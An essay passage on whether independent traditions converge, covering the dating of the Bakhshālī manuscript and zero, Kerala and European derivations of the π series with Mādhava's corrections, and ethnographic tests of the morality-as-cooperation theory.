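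Oxford's later tests supported the historians on the date. Chivall, Lladó-Buisán and colleagues, in *Radiocarbon dating of the Bakhshālī manuscript*, report that a second sample from the "third-century" leaf dated from 901–1032 and that the first result was inaccurate. They excluded the "eighth-century" leaf as an outlier. In their revised model, production of the manuscript began between 799 and 892 and ended between 900 and 1102. These dates are for the bark, and the writing could be later.

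The manuscript therefore does not contain the oldest known zero. An inscription at Gwalior in India dated 876 has zeros, and stones from Cambodia and Sumatra have zeros in dates from the 680s. *The Elusive Origin of Zero*, an opinion article in Scientific American, argues from the stones that zero originated in Sumatra. But the dates on them follow an Indian calendar, and Joseph mentions a Syrian bishop who was already praising Indian calculation with nine signs in 662. Zero may therefore have reached Southeast Asia from India, even if the oldest surviving examples are Southeast Asian.

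### Societies that did without

Of the seven traditions that invented written numbers independently, four came to use place value (Mesopotamia, China, the Maya and the Inka) and three did not (Egypt, the Indus Valley and the Bambara). With the invented probabilities from the first worked example, this record favours push over accident by about 1,500 to 1. That ratio is too high, because the example's 0.05 chance of an accidental find is too low for place value. A notation has to show which power of the base each sign belongs to, and Chrisomalis finds only two basic ways to do this, by the sign itself or by its position. Choosing position by accident is much more likely than stumbling on a triangle with sides of 12,709, 13,500 and 18,541. If the chance of an accidental find were 0.25, the same record would favour push by only about 5 to 1.

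Literate societies also did without place value for a very long time. Chrisomalis lists 28 notations that lasted at least 1,000 years, and 22 of them are additive. Egyptian hieroglyphic numerals lasted about 3,650 years. Many of the 22 are related, and some belonged to societies that also had a positional system, so they don't count as 22 independent failures to invent place value. Modern positional numerals are also too recent for many versions to have lasted 1,000 years. Still, people evidently built empires and wrote advanced mathematics without positional numerals.

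Some people who knew about place value chose to use it only for certain jobs. Babylonian scribes used it in mathematics and astronomy and kept an additive notation for other purposes. Greek astronomers used it for fractions but wrote whole numbers with letters, as other Greeks did. Reviewing Chrisomalis's later book in SIAM News (2014), the computer scientist Ernest Davis explains that in most times and places people calculated with their fingers, an abacus or counting sticks rather than with written numbers, and then wrote down the answer. Roman numerals are awkward for long multiplication, but that didn't matter to someone with an abacus. Additive notations can also be shorter than place-value ones. The number 100,000,000 takes two signs in Ethiopian numerals and nine in modern ones.

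Place-value notation is now used almost everywhere. Chrisomalis counts 31 cases in which a place-value notation replaced an additive one and only two, both doubtful, of the reverse. He attributes the trend to the power of societies whose administrators and scientists found place-value numerals useful, not to any inherent superiority. His explanation still implies that the numerals were better for administration and science. But the numerals that spread were mostly Indian numerals and their Arabic and European descendants, so they spread by diffusion and add very little to the number of independent inventions.

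### Reinventing a tool and rediscovering a truth

Place value is a tool, so an Egyptian accountant who wrote numbers without it was not making a mistake, whereas a surveyor who thought that a 3 by 4 rectangle had a diagonal of 6 would have been wrong in any country. When separate groups invent place value, the best explanation is usually that they had the same problem, such as handling large numbers with only a few signs. Minds without that problem, or with a better solution, would have no reason to invent it. The same would be true of moral rules if they are tools for cooperation.

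Some features of number notation come from human bodies and minds. Davis reports that every base in Chrisomalis's survey is a multiple of ten, which probably has more to do with fingers than with numbers. In systems that repeat a sign, such as the Roman III, people nearly always group the repeated signs in sets of five or fewer. Chrisomalis attributes this to the limits of human perception and memory. Non-human minds with different bodies and better memories might share neither regularity, however widespread both are among humans.

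Place value depends on a mathematical truth. In any base, there is exactly one way to write each whole number with digits smaller than the base, ignoring leading zeros. In base 60, for example, 3,645 can only be written as 1, 0, 45. The notation would be unreliable if this were false, so anyone who uses it successfully relies on this fact, even if nobody has stated or proved it. The reinvention of place value is therefore indirect evidence that separate groups were dealing with the same arithmetic.

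Brahmagupta's rules for zero are more like the Pythagorean relation, because anyone who adds zero to the ordinary numbers and keeps the usual laws of arithmetic has to accept that 5 × 0 = 0. But the evidence that separate cultures found these rules is much weaker than the evidence for place value. People in China calculated successfully with empty places on the counting board, and an Egyptian bookkeeper could record that subtracting equal amounts left nothing, but the earliest known general rules for zero are Indian. Arabic and European mathematicians learned about zero from India.

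## Infinite series in Kerala and in Europe

Mathematicians in Kerala knew some formulas about circles long before Europeans did. Historians can trace zero's route from India to Europe, but they have looked for a similar route for these formulas and found none. The formulas are a better test of independent discovery than zero or the Pythagorean relation, because they are much harder to find by chance and both sides recorded their reasoning.

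Some infinite series, or endless sums, grow without limit, but others settle on a definite value. The Kerala astronomer Nīlakaṇṭha, who was born around 1444, asked how anyone can know that a sum rises to a certain value and no further. Ramasubramanian (2022), in *The history and historiography of the discovery of calculus in India*, sets out Nīlakaṇṭha's answer for 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …, where each term is a quarter of the one before. One third is 1/4 plus 1/12. The leftover 1/12 is 1/16 plus 1/48, and so on. At every stage, the amount still missing from 1/3 is a third of the last term. This amount never reaches zero but becomes as small as anyone likes, so the series adds up to 1/3.

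The best-known Kerala series is π/4 = 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …. A Sanskrit verse gives it as a rule for finding a circle's circumference by taking four times the diameter, then alternately subtracting and adding that quantity divided by 3, 5, 7 and so on. Later Kerala writers credit Mādhava, who lived from about 1340 to 1425, though his own writings on the series are lost. The attribution depends on a chain of teachers that began when Mādhava taught Parameśvara. Roy reports in *Series and Products in the Development of Mathematics* that Parameśvara's son taught both Nīlakaṇṭha and Jyeṣṭhadeva. Jyeṣṭhadeva's *Yuktibhāṣā*, from about 1530, has the fullest proofs. In Europe, James Gregory and Gottfried Leibniz worked on the same series in the 1670s, and many mathematicians now call it the Mādhava-Leibniz series.

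### The Kerala derivation

The proof in the *Yuktibhāṣā* calculates the length of an eighth of a circle:

1. Draw a square around a circle of radius 1, so that the midpoint of each side touches the circle. The distance from a midpoint to a corner is 1. Lines from the centre to those two points cut off an eighth of the circumference, which has length π/4.
2. Divide the line from the midpoint to the corner into n equal parts, and join each dividing point to the centre. The joining lines cut the arc into n small pieces.
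3. Similar triangles show that each piece of arc has a length of roughly 1/n divided by the product of the two joining lines on either side of it. If n is large, those lines are almost equal, so the square of either one will do. By the Pythagorean relation, the square of the line to the *i*th point is 1 + (i/n)².
4. The length of each piece is therefore about 1/n times 1/(1 + x), where x is (i/n)². Since 1/(1 + x) equals 1 − x × 1/(1 + x), substituting this formula into itself again and again produces 1 − x + x² − x³ + ….
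5. Add up the pieces. The 1s contribute n × 1/n, which is 1. The x terms contribute the sum of the squares of the whole numbers up to n, divided by n³, and this approaches 1/3 as n grows. The x² terms approach 1/5 in the same way, and so on. The total is 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + ….

The approximation in the third step is harmless because its error shrinks as the number of parts grows. With ten parts, the sum is 0.810 or 0.760, depending on which of the two lines one squares, and π/4 (about 0.785) lies between them. With a thousand parts, the two sums differ by only 0.0005. The fifth step needs a rule for sums of powers. For example, the squares of the numbers up to 100 add up to 338,350, which is 0.338 of 100³, and for the numbers up to 1,000 the fraction is 0.334. Jyeṣṭhadeva derived the rule for each power from the rule for the previous one, using what Ramasubramanian calls essentially mathematical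 induction.

If the tangent line has length x instead of 1, the same argument gives the length of the matching arc as x − x³/3 + x⁵/5 − …, the arctangent series. Kerala mathematicians knew when this method would fail. Stenhouse (2021), in *Infinite series*, quotes a Kerala commentary that states the rule and restricts it to the smaller of an arc and its complement (the arc that completes the quarter-circle), because otherwise the terms will not shrink towards zero.

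### The European derivation

Leibniz started from the area of a circle. Harikrishna, Rao and Bhat (2026) explain in *Madhava's Pi-Series in the Modern Context* that he could find the area under curves such as y = x² but not under a circle. He therefore cut part of the circle into thin triangles that met at a point, and showed that each had half the area of a thin rectangle under a second, simpler curve. For a quarter of a circle with radius 1, this shows that the area, π/4, equals 1 minus the area under t²/(1 + t²) between t = 0 and t = 1. Leibniz expanded the fraction into t² − t⁴ + t⁶ − … and used the known rule that the area under tⁿ between 0 and 1 is 1/(n + 1).

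Gregory derived the arctangent series by yet another method, repeated differentiation (finding the rate of change, then the rate of change of that rate, and so on). According to Harikrishna and colleagues, he did not set x = 1, the step that gives the series for π. Mathematical Reviews' *The discovery of the series formula for π* indicates that he and Leibniz worked independently. But they drew on much of the same earlier European mathematics, so it is safer to count them as one tradition.

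Neither the Kerala proof nor Leibniz's is complete by modern standards. Harikrishna and colleagues had to fill in details of the Kerala argument, including a proof that the total error in the small arcs vanishes. Leibniz used his expansion at t = 1, where it does not converge, and a theorem by Niels Abel later justified the result.

The two proofs start differently but then take similar steps. Both expand nearly the same fraction, and the European rule for areas under tⁿ is the Kerala rule for sums of powers in another form.

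### The correction terms

The series is a poor way to calculate π because it converges so slowly. Multiplied by 4, its first four partial sums are 4, 2.67, 3.47 and 2.90, and ten terms give only 3.0418. Kerala mathematicians compensated by estimating the sum of the remaining terms.

Suppose one person stops after n terms, another stops one term earlier, and each adds or subtracts a correction. If both corrections were perfect, both people would get the same answer, so the two corrections would have to add up to the size of the nth term, 1/(2n − 1). A correction of 1/(4n) after n terms nearly meets this condition. At n = 10, the two corrections are 1/40 and 1/36, which add up to 0.05278, and the nth term is 1/19, or 0.05263.

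Krishnachandran (2024), in *On Mādhava and his correction terms for the Mādhava-Leibniz series for π*, sets out three corrections of increasing accuracy. The Kerala texts use the simplest only as a step towards the second. After ten terms, they have these effects:

| Correction | Value of π after ten terms |
|---|---|
| none | 3.04183962 |
| 1/(4n) | 3.14183962 |
| n/(4n² + 1) | 3.14159024 |
| (n² + 1)/(4n³ + 5n) | 3.14159271 |

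The true value is 3.14159265. The uncorrected series would take about 19 million terms to get as close as the last row does with ten.

It isn't clear how Mādhava found the third correction. Ramasubramanian thinks the *Yuktibhāṣā* explains it, whereas Krishnachandran says that the surviving texts justify only the first two. Krishnachandran describes a 1990 proposal by the Japanese historians Hayashi, Kusuba and Yano, who supposed that Mādhava took a good value of π, worked out the error after a few terms, and wrote it as a fraction within a fraction. The error is close to 1/(12 + 1/(3 + 1/3)) after three terms, 1/(16 + 1/(4 + 1/4)) after four, and 1/(20 + 1/(5 + 1/5)) after five. These fractions follow an easily seen pattern, which is exactly the third correction. If this proposal is right, Mādhava may have spotted the correction in the numbers without proving it.

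A tradition could pick up a bare formula from elsewhere without anyone there being able to justify it. The corrections make that very unlikely for Kerala, since whoever devised them must have understood how the remainder of the series behaves, and Europe had no such corrections to pass on. Harikrishna and colleagues report that Gregory and Leibniz offered no way to speed up the slow convergence, and that the methods Euler, Stirling and others later devised for speeding up series differ from Mādhava's. The nearest European parallel is the infinite continued fraction for π that William Brouncker found in the mid-seventeenth century. MacTutor's *Indian Mathematics* compares the two because the historian D. T. Whiteside showed that the exact correction is also a continued fraction. The two traditions therefore had exactly the same series, but Europe did not match everything Kerala mathematicians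 knew about it.

### Did the series travel?

The first accusation of borrowing was made against Indian mathematicians. In the 1820s Charles Whish, a British official in south India, told colleagues that Indians had discovered the series. One of them, George Hyne, replied that Europeans had passed it to "some learned Natives in modern times", as quoted by Ramasubramanian. John Warren, a former director of the Madras observatory, sided with Hyne, even though he had watched an astronomer who knew no European geometry work through the first five terms. Hyne was wrong, because the *Yuktibhāṣā* predates Gregory and Leibniz by some 140 years. Whish's paper on the Kerala texts appeared in 1834, after his death, and most European historians ignored its contents for about a century.

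Europe could, at least chronologically, have borrowed Kerala's work on infinite series. *Kerala Mathematics and Its Possible Transmission to Europe* (Almeida and Joseph, 2011) proposes that Jesuit missionaries carried it home. Portuguese ships linked Kerala directly to Lisbon from the end of the fifteenth century. Jesuits lived in the region from the 1540s, and several who arrived from 1578 had serious mathematical training. They had a motive, because the spring equinox had drifted from 21 March to 11 March and the Church wanted better astronomy to correct the calendar. One of them, Matteo Ricci, wrote that he needed "an intelligent Brahmin or an honest Moor" to explain local timekeeping. The Jesuits were also on good terms with the royal family of Cochin, whose later members owned and studied mathematical manuscripts.

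Almeida and Joseph also cite similarities in method. In the 1650s the English mathematician John Wallis handled sums of powers much as the *Yuktibhāṣā* does, treating n + 1 as n when n is very large. In 1657 Pierre de Fermat challenged other mathematicians to find a square number that gives another square when multiplied by 61 and increased by 1. The Indian mathematician Bhāskara had solved the same problem in the twelfth century. The smallest answer is the square of 226,153,980.

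The shared choice of 61 is weak evidence of copying. Its smallest solution is larger than that of any other number up to 100, so anybody who understood the problem and wanted to make it hard might pick it. The match with Wallis is also weak evidence, because anyone who tries to measure a curve by cutting it into many small pieces will soon need the sums of powers, and will find that the difference between n and n + 1 stops mattering when n is large. Similar methods are good evidence of copying when people had several other ways to proceed. Supporters of a common origin for Greek and Indian geometry claimed that this was true of the construction they cited.

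Joseph and Almeida spent three years searching Indian texts and Vatican archives for direct evidence of transmission, according to Discover's *Calculus Was Developed in Medieval India*. The historian Kim Plofker's review of Joseph's book on the Kerala school (Plofker (2013), in *A Passage to Infinity*) reports that the project examined letters, reports and Indian manuscripts connected with the Jesuits, some previously uncatalogued, and that Joseph acknowledges it found no such evidence. Ugo Baldini, who took part in the research, went further, concluding that there is no information about any Jesuit mathematician managing to study an advanced Indian text, let alone send one home.

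Joseph, following Arun Bala, then suggested that craftsmen and navigators might have passed on shortened versions of the series as rules for calculation, and that European mathematicians might have rebuilt the theory without knowing where the rules came from. Almeida and Joseph note that this would explain why the Jesuit letters don't mention the series. But the omission is very weak evidence for transmission, because independent discovery would explain it too. A Kerala rule in a European navigation manual from before 1670 would be much stronger evidence.

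The correction terms also count against both routes, because Leibniz had the series without any correction. One of the Kerala commentaries gives the series and the second correction in the same run of verses, so a Jesuit who copied the passage would probably have copied both. A navigator would have had little use for the series without the correction.

### How much evidence a claim of borrowing needs

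Joseph complains of a double standard. Historians have accepted that Indian astronomy came from Greece based on earlier dates, possible routes of transmission and similar methods. All three are present for Kerala and Europe, but in that case historians ask for documents. Almeida and Joseph cite B. L. van der Waerden, who was confident that Bhāskara's work on problems like the one with 61 came from a lost Greek treatise.

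The complaint is partly right. Plofker agrees that older scholarship had a great deal of Eurocentric bias and that methods for testing claims of transmission are still undeveloped. But she denies that historians today would accept the weaker arguments Joseph cites, and she sees a relevant difference between the Babylonian and Kerala cases. Surviving Greek sources contain no clear record of how Euclid's geometrical algebra developed, so it is reasonable to suspect a Babylonian influence. The development of calculus in Europe, however, is very well documented, and nobody has found a trace of Kerala material in it. Both proposals have Europeans borrowing from further east, so a preference for Europe would not explain why she treats them differently.

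Katz reports in *Ideas of Calculus in Islam and India* that several Europeans worked out the rule for areas under xⁿ in the 1630s. Nicolaus Mercator published the expansion of 1/(1 + x) shortly before Leibniz used it. Stenhouse quotes Plofker's observation that no Latin translations or summaries of the Kerala texts are known from the period, and that the European pioneers never mention an Indian source for their ideas.

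Finding no trace of borrowing is stronger evidence against it where records are rich than where they are poor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that borrowing would leave a visible trace 80% of the time where records are rich but only 5% of the time where they are poor. A fruitless search would then divide the odds of borrowing by five in the first case and leave them almost unchanged in the second. Someone applying the same standard to both cases could therefore reach different conclusions without being biased. For the same reason, a lack of documents should not count for much against borrowing between ancient India and its neighbours, whichever side did the borrowing.

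There were most likely two independent discoveries, one in Kerala and one in Europe. The two traditions were already linked, however, because Indian astronomers had learned from Greek ones and Europeans calculated with numerals that came from India. Katz reports that Newton thought he had invented power series (series in rising powers of x, like the arctangent series) by analogy with infinite decimals, an analogy he would have been very unlikely to draw if he had used Roman numerals.

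### What Kerala mathematicians did not develop

The two basic operations of calculus are finding how fast a quantity changes and adding up infinitely many tiny pieces. Newton and Leibniz turned them into general methods and recognised that each reverses the other. Indian astronomers had special cases of both. By the tenth century they knew that the rate of change of a sine is a cosine, and they used this to calculate the daily motion of planets. The *Yuktibhāṣā* adds up tiny pieces of arc. Mādhava's school also had the sine and cosine series that Newton later found, but Ramasubramanian notes that they confined themselves to the circle and certain trigonometric functions, while Europeans studied arbitrary curves.

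In an essay for The Wire, the molecular biologist Phani Kurada argues that the difference lay in what the mathematics was for. Kerala astronomers needed accurate tables, and once the series were more precise than any instrument, they had no need to go further. Newton wanted to know what general method a series belonged to, and each answer raised more questions.

This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation. At least some of these mathematicians were interested in the circle for its own sake. Mādhava's value of π is correct to 11 decimal places, but five or six are plenty for an instrument that can distinguish one minute of arc, or 1/21,600 of a circle. According to Krishnachandran, Śaṅkara Varman, a later member of the school, gave π to 17 places. Krishnachandran also suspects that Kerala mathematicians calculated π from a different, much faster series. If so, they refined the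 corrections to the slow series without needing them for the calculation.

Almeida and Joseph quote another explanation from the historian Ronald Calinger, that Kerala mathematicians lacked a convenient notation and a concept of a trigonometric function. They object to judging Kerala mathematics by the standards of a European tradition that took its ideal of generality from Euclid. This is a fair objection to ranking the two traditions, but it also implies that people can reach the same series without sharing the aims that led Europeans to generalise it. Lack of time doesn't explain the difference either, since more than four centuries separate Mādhava's birth from Śaṅkara Varman's, whereas in Europe the series for π and the general calculus arrived within about two decades of each other.

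## Seven cooperative rules in the ethnographic record

Historians can date the *Yuktibhāṣā* and name the teachers behind it, but nobody has a comparable record of how people first came to admire courage or condemn theft. The evidence for moral convergence comes mostly from surveys that compare ethnographers' accounts of many societies. Two of the most ambitious surveys tested morality-as-cooperation, a theory that Oliver Scott Curry of the University of Oxford developed with colleagues. It holds that morals are solutions to recurrent problems of cooperation. Researchers can therefore use those problems to predict which rules people will approve of before checking the ethnographic evidence.

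### Seven problems and seven rules

Game theory is the mathematics of situations in which one party's best choice depends on what the others choose. In a zero-sum game, such as poker, whatever one player wins another loses, while in a non-zero-sum game everyone can gain or everyone can lose. Curry and colleagues treat cooperation as a way of reaching the better outcomes in non-zero-sum games. They describe seven problems that humans have long faced, and predict that people everywhere will think the solutions morally good.

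One problem is how much to give up for relatives. In the 1960s the biologist William Hamilton worked out that natural selection favours a gene that makes its carriers help their kin if rb > c, a condition now called Hamilton's rule. c is the number of offspring the helper forgoes, b is the number of extra offspring the relative has, and r is how closely the two are related. Roughly, r is the chance that the relative has inherited the same gene from a shared ancestor. It is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for first cousins.

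Suppose a woman who shares food with her sister has one fewer child as a result, while the sister has three more. Then rb is 1/2 × 3, or 1.5, which is more than the one child she loses, so a gene for such sharing will become more common. If she gives the food to a cousin instead, rb is only 0.375 and the gene will become rarer. The cousin would have to gain more than eight children for the gene to spread. From this reasoning, Curry and colleagues predict that people will approve of caring for children and helping relatives. They also predict that people will disapprove of incest, because inbreeding harms the offspring.

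Unrelated people can gain from exchanging favours if they meet often enough. Suppose the giver of a favour loses 1 and the receiver gains 3. Two people who swap favours each gain 2 per round, but someone who takes a favour and gives nothing back gains 3. Now suppose the other person plays tit-for-tat, starting with a favour and then copying whatever the partner did last time, and each round has a probability w of being followed by another. An honest partner can expect 2/(1 − w) in total, while a constant cheat gets 3 once and nothing afterwards, so honesty is better if w is more than 1/3. This is Hamilton's rule with the chance of meeting again in place of relatedness (wb > c, where b is the receiver's gain and c is the giver's loss). The theory predicts that people will value trust, gratitude and returning favours, and also revenge, since tit-for-tat works only if cheats suffer for cheating.

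Coordination is a simpler problem. Two hunting parties may need to meet in the same valley without caring which one. Traditions, leaders and badges of membership help people make matching choices, so the theory predicts that people will approve of loyalty to their group and of following local customs.

The other four rules are about disputes over things like food, territory and mates. Curry and colleagues count settling a dispute as cooperation because a fight can leave both sides worse off. If winning a prize is worth 2 and losing a fight is worth −10, two evenly matched fighters can each expect (2 − 10)/2, or −4. They do better if each displays its strength and the weaker one backs down, so the theory predicts that people will approve of both bravery and deference. They could also divide the prize, equally if they have equal bargaining power, which corresponds to fairness, or let whoever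 had it first keep it, which corresponds to respect for property. A rule that the newcomer always takes the prize would also prevent the fight, so respect for prior possession isn't the only mathematical solution.

In *Mapping morality with a compass*, Curry, Jones Chesters and Van Lissa (2019) also propose that people will not moralise ways of surviving that don't involve cooperation, such as choosing a habitat or avoiding predators.

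### The survey of 60 societies

Curry and colleagues tested the seven predictions on the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographies that anthropologists have indexed by subject, paragraph by paragraph. They used the archive's sample of 60 societies, chosen at random within six regions of the world. To qualify, a society needed at least 1,200 pages of reliable material in the archive and a trained ethnographer who had stayed there for more than a year and had a working knowledge of the language.

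The researchers collected the paragraphs indexed under ethics or norms and used keyword searches to find more. After removing duplicates, they had 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources, published between 1704 and 2009. Of these, 761 recorded whether people thought at least one of the seven behaviours was good or bad. Some paragraphs covered several behaviours, so there were 962 observations in total. In 961 of them, people considered the behaviour good.

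The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia. One ethnographer wrote that among them "to steal openly from others is admirable" because it shows dominance. Seven other paragraphs recorded that the Chuuk approved of respecting property, so Curry and colleagues interpret the case as one cooperative value, respect for displays of strength, overriding another.

Quartz's *the seven moral rules that supposedly unite humanity* quotes Curry's summary that "Everyone everywhere shares a common moral code." The frequencies are less tidy:

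| Behaviour | Positive paragraphs | Societies | Share of the 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 218 | 54 | 90% |
| Helping kin | 214 | 47 | 78% |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 44 | 73% |
| Reciprocating | 151 | 43 | 72% |
| Respecting superiors | 133 | 35 | 58% |
| Being brave | 101 | 32 | 53% |
| Dividing disputed resources | 17 | 9 | 15% |

The average society had evidence for 4.4 of the seven behaviours. Only the Libyan Bedouin and the Hokkien of Taiwan had evidence for all seven, while the Somali and the Khasi of India had evidence for only one. Of the 420 combinations of 60 societies and seven behaviours, 156 (37%) had no evidence.

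A blank in the record is neither a counterexample nor a confirmation. Ethnographers didn't set out to record these seven values, and Curry and colleagues found that societies with more paragraphs in the archive tended to show more of them (a correlation of 0.43), so fuller records would probably fill many of the gaps. The blanks also leave the claim of no counterexamples much better supported for some rules than for others. Even if 28% of the world's societies thought it bad to divide a disputed resource, a random sample of nine would miss all of them about 5% of the time. For property, with 54 societies, the chance of missing every exception would be the same if a little over 5% of the world's societies were exceptions. Both calculations treat the societies as unrelated, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

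Curry and colleagues acknowledge that their sample reduces Galton's problem without fully solving it, and that societies outside the sample might contradict the theory. They could record only whether a value was present, not how strongly people held it. They found no significant difference between regions in how often the values appeared, but with around ten societies per region, only a large difference would have been easy to detect.

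### How the coders reached 961 out of 962

Curry and Mullins independently read all 3,460 paragraphs, then met to settle their differences. They judged 1,426 relevant. A third coder, who didn't know the hypothesis, coded only those 1,426, so nobody unaware of the hypothesis checked the 2,034 excluded paragraphs.

The usual measure of agreement between coders is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Across the seven behaviours it was 0.58, which the researchers call moderate. It ranged from 0.75 for property to 0.14 for fairness. For fairness, the authors and the third coder agreed that 1,219 paragraphs contained no evidence and 22 did. Only the authors saw evidence in another 37, and only the third coder saw it in another 148. They agreed on 87% of the paragraphs, but two people who marked paragraphs at random, each finding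 evidence as often as these coders did, would agree on about 85%.

The third coder had been counting sharing of any kind. The records contained plenty of praise for sharing, but the authors wanted only cases in which dividing something settled or prevented a dispute, because general generosity might be directed at kin or friends. The 15% for fairness is probably low partly because the category was so narrow. The published totals come from after all three coders had discussed and resolved their disagreements.

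A more serious problem is that coders were instructed to count the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. A sentence about how property rights pass from father to son would therefore count as evidence that people think it good to respect property. It is unclear how many of the 961 positive observations depend on mentions like this, but some clearly don't. One ethnographer reported that the Amhara of Ethiopia see the neglect of kinship obligations as a sign of evil character, and another that the Kapauku of New Guinea have a word for justice that means "half-half".

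Some of the categories are also broad enough to include opposite responses to the same event. Under reciprocity, the codebook lists both seeking revenge for an injury and forgiving people who apologise. If one society requires a man to avenge his brother and another requires him to accept an apology, both count as valuing reciprocity. The general category looks universal, but earlier studies of revenge, a much more specific rule, found much less agreement. According to Curry and colleagues' supplement, one study found revenge prescribed in 48 of 80 societies, and another found vengeance by kin groups legitimate in 90 of 168.

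The coders did at least look for negative cases. Curry and colleagues report that the coders never disagreed about whether a paragraph was positive or negative, only about whether it was relevant. More careful coding would probably change the frequencies more than the near-absence of condemnation.

### Counting moral words in 256 societies

Reading paragraphs is slow, so Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, used a computer to cover more of the archive. For each of the seven values, their method counts how many words in a paragraph appear on a list. The researchers and five colleagues suggested the first entries, such as "gallant" for heroism and "split the difference" for fairness. The researchers then used a database to find related words and removed the mistakes, such as synonyms for male genitalia, which came up because the group list included "member".

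They applied the lists to 9,653 paragraphs indexed under ethics, from 256 societies including the original 60. Family words were the most common, at 0.92% of all words, and fairness words the least common, at 0.04%. These two figures aren't directly comparable, because some lists are longer and contain words that are more common.

Comparing the same list across regions is more informative. Heroism words made up 0.91% of the average European paragraph and 0.27% of the average North American one. Alfano and colleagues describe the regional differences as small because region accounted for less than 6% of the variation in any of the seven scores. How people made their living, for instance by herding or by intensive farming, accounted for even less. A threefold difference between regional averages can still be small compared with the differences between paragraphs, because most paragraphs contain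 no words from a given list and a few contain many.

The researchers checked the word counts against the earlier hand coding. The counts correctly predicted whether a value was present about 80% of the time, but this figure overstates how well the method worked. Hand coders found family values in only 138 of 2,436 paragraphs from the original societies. The word counts correctly flagged 110 of these but also flagged 469 others, so four out of five positive results were wrong. A program that always answered "no" for family values would have been right 94% of the time. Kappa ranged from 0.08 for fairness to 0.25 for family.

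False positives make values look more widespread than they are. In the original 60 societies, 58% appeared to have fairness values by word count, compared with 15% by hand coding. Alfano and colleagues argue that word counts probably overestimate by a similar amount in the 196 new societies, so the true frequencies there are about the same as in the original 60. This is plausible, since average word counts were similar in both groups. But the inference only concerns how common the values are, and it adds little to the more important claim that nobody condemns them. As the researchers point out, word counts can't distinguish a statement that helping one's family is good from a statement that it is bad.

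Alfano and colleagues read some of the paragraphs and found several that resembled the Chuuk case. The Bedouin took pride in taking an enemy's cattle. Greek shepherds admired an animal thief who escaped capture, and so did the thief's victims. Pashtun adults in northern Pakistan encouraged children to steal. The !Kung of southern Africa attached no value to fighting, and their heroes were healers. Alfano and colleagues think these cases show values competing rather than a society rejecting one of them. That fits the theft cases, where the ethnographers mention courage, skill and self-reliance in their explanations. It fits the !Kung less well, because the passage doesn't describe any value that competed with bravery.

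Language models now offer an alternative to word lists. In *MoVa* (2025), a model is given a passage and answers 1 or 0 for each of the seven values. This should avoid many of the errors from reading words out of context, but the model is asked only whether a text "involves" a value, so its answers still don't record approval or disapproval. They may also reflect the model's own assumptions. For *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (2026), Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues asked models to estimate the moral norms of 48 nations and compared the answers with surveys of 90,802 people. The models were more accurate about Western societies and stereotyped others, especially in the Middle East. Labelling a passage is easier than estimating a nation's moral norms, but a model could still fill gaps in an ethnographer's account with a stereotype.

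In a better replication, people with no stake in the theory would recode all 3,460 paragraphs by hand, noting indifference as well as praise and blame. The Morality-as-Cooperation Lab at Oxford lists other current projects: a larger dictionary, a cross-cultural study using its questionnaire, and research on whether moral values are heritable.

### Objections and replies

In one of the comments published with the 60-society survey, the psychologist Paul Bloom asked what would falsify the theory. He asked whether utilitarians who deny that family ties have any special moral weight, or anarchists who reject deference to superiors, are counterexamples. Curry and colleagues replied that they had searched for societies with such views and found none, so these people are probably outliers. They suggested several explanations, for example that utilitarians might have few family commitments, or might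 be trying to invent a new morality that will fail because it isn't a stable solution.

The first part of this reply is good. A claim about what whole societies value can be true even if a few philosophers dissent, and this one could have failed when it was checked against 60 societies. The reply's explanations for the dissenters are less convincing because it offers so many. Unless the theory can be used to predict which explanation applies, it could accommodate almost any individual's opinion.

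Bloom also argued that morality covers much more than cooperation. People everywhere care about what happens to corpses and about other people's sex lives. Someone who walks up to a stranger and punches him will be in trouble in any community. He wrote that outrage at a man who has sex with a pig has nothing to do with whether the man is a good cooperator.

People condemn battery but often approve of the same blow as punishment or self-defence, and the authors argue convincingly that cooperation helps to explain the difference. They think rules about corpses may protect public health. Their account of sexual morality is more mixed. Infidelity breaks an agreement and incest harms close kin, so both fit the theory fairly easily. The authors suggest that people see bestiality and male masturbation as signs of being unable to attract a mate. That might explain why a man would be embarrassed,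 but not why his neighbours would want to punish him.

Other researchers share the concern about coverage, which matters because a survey that looks only for seven values can't find others. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* objects that the theory neglects disgust and purity. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* starts from lists of acts that traditional societies believed would bring divine punishment, and questions whether current theories represent the full range of non-Western moral concerns.

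The psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban pointed to norms that leave everyone worse off. They cited India's prohibition on killing cows, which in their account led to overgrazing and starvation, and bans on selling kidneys, which prevent trades that would benefit both sides. They also noted that most people think it wrong to kill one person to save five, although saving five would be better for the group.

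Curry and colleagues answered that moral rules are strategies that people follow, not calculations of the best result in each case. Such strategies will sometimes fail, particularly in new situations such as organ transplants. This answer works well for the case of killing one to save five, since a group may do better with a firm rule against killing than with members who kill whenever doing so seems to save more lives. It works less well for the Indian ban on beef, because eating cows is not a new situation. Curry and colleagues proposed that Indians may see cows as family, as symbols of the group, as deserving gratitude or as signs of wealth. Any of these could be true, but nobody would have predicted a ban on beef from them.

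In a later essay, *The evolved functions of morality*, Kurzban argues that the theory explains the wrong thing. Hamilton's rule explains why a woman feeds her own sister, but not why she condemns a stranger who lets his sister go hungry, and Kurzban thinks a theory of morality mainly has to explain such condemnation. He and Peter DeScioli propose that moral judgment evolved to help bystanders choose sides. Being on the losing side of a quarrel is dangerous, so everyone benefits from agreeing beforehand that whoever commits certain acts is in the wrong. It hardly matters which acts these are, as long as people agree on them.

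Kurzban's theory easily explains harmful norms, but on its own it gives no reason to expect the same seven values in society after society. On that point, the survey favours Curry's theory. However, Kurzban adds that cultures tend to lose rules that seriously harm them, such as the ban on charging interest. With that addition, his theory also predicts that most surviving rules will be compatible with cooperation, so the survey does little to distinguish the two theories.

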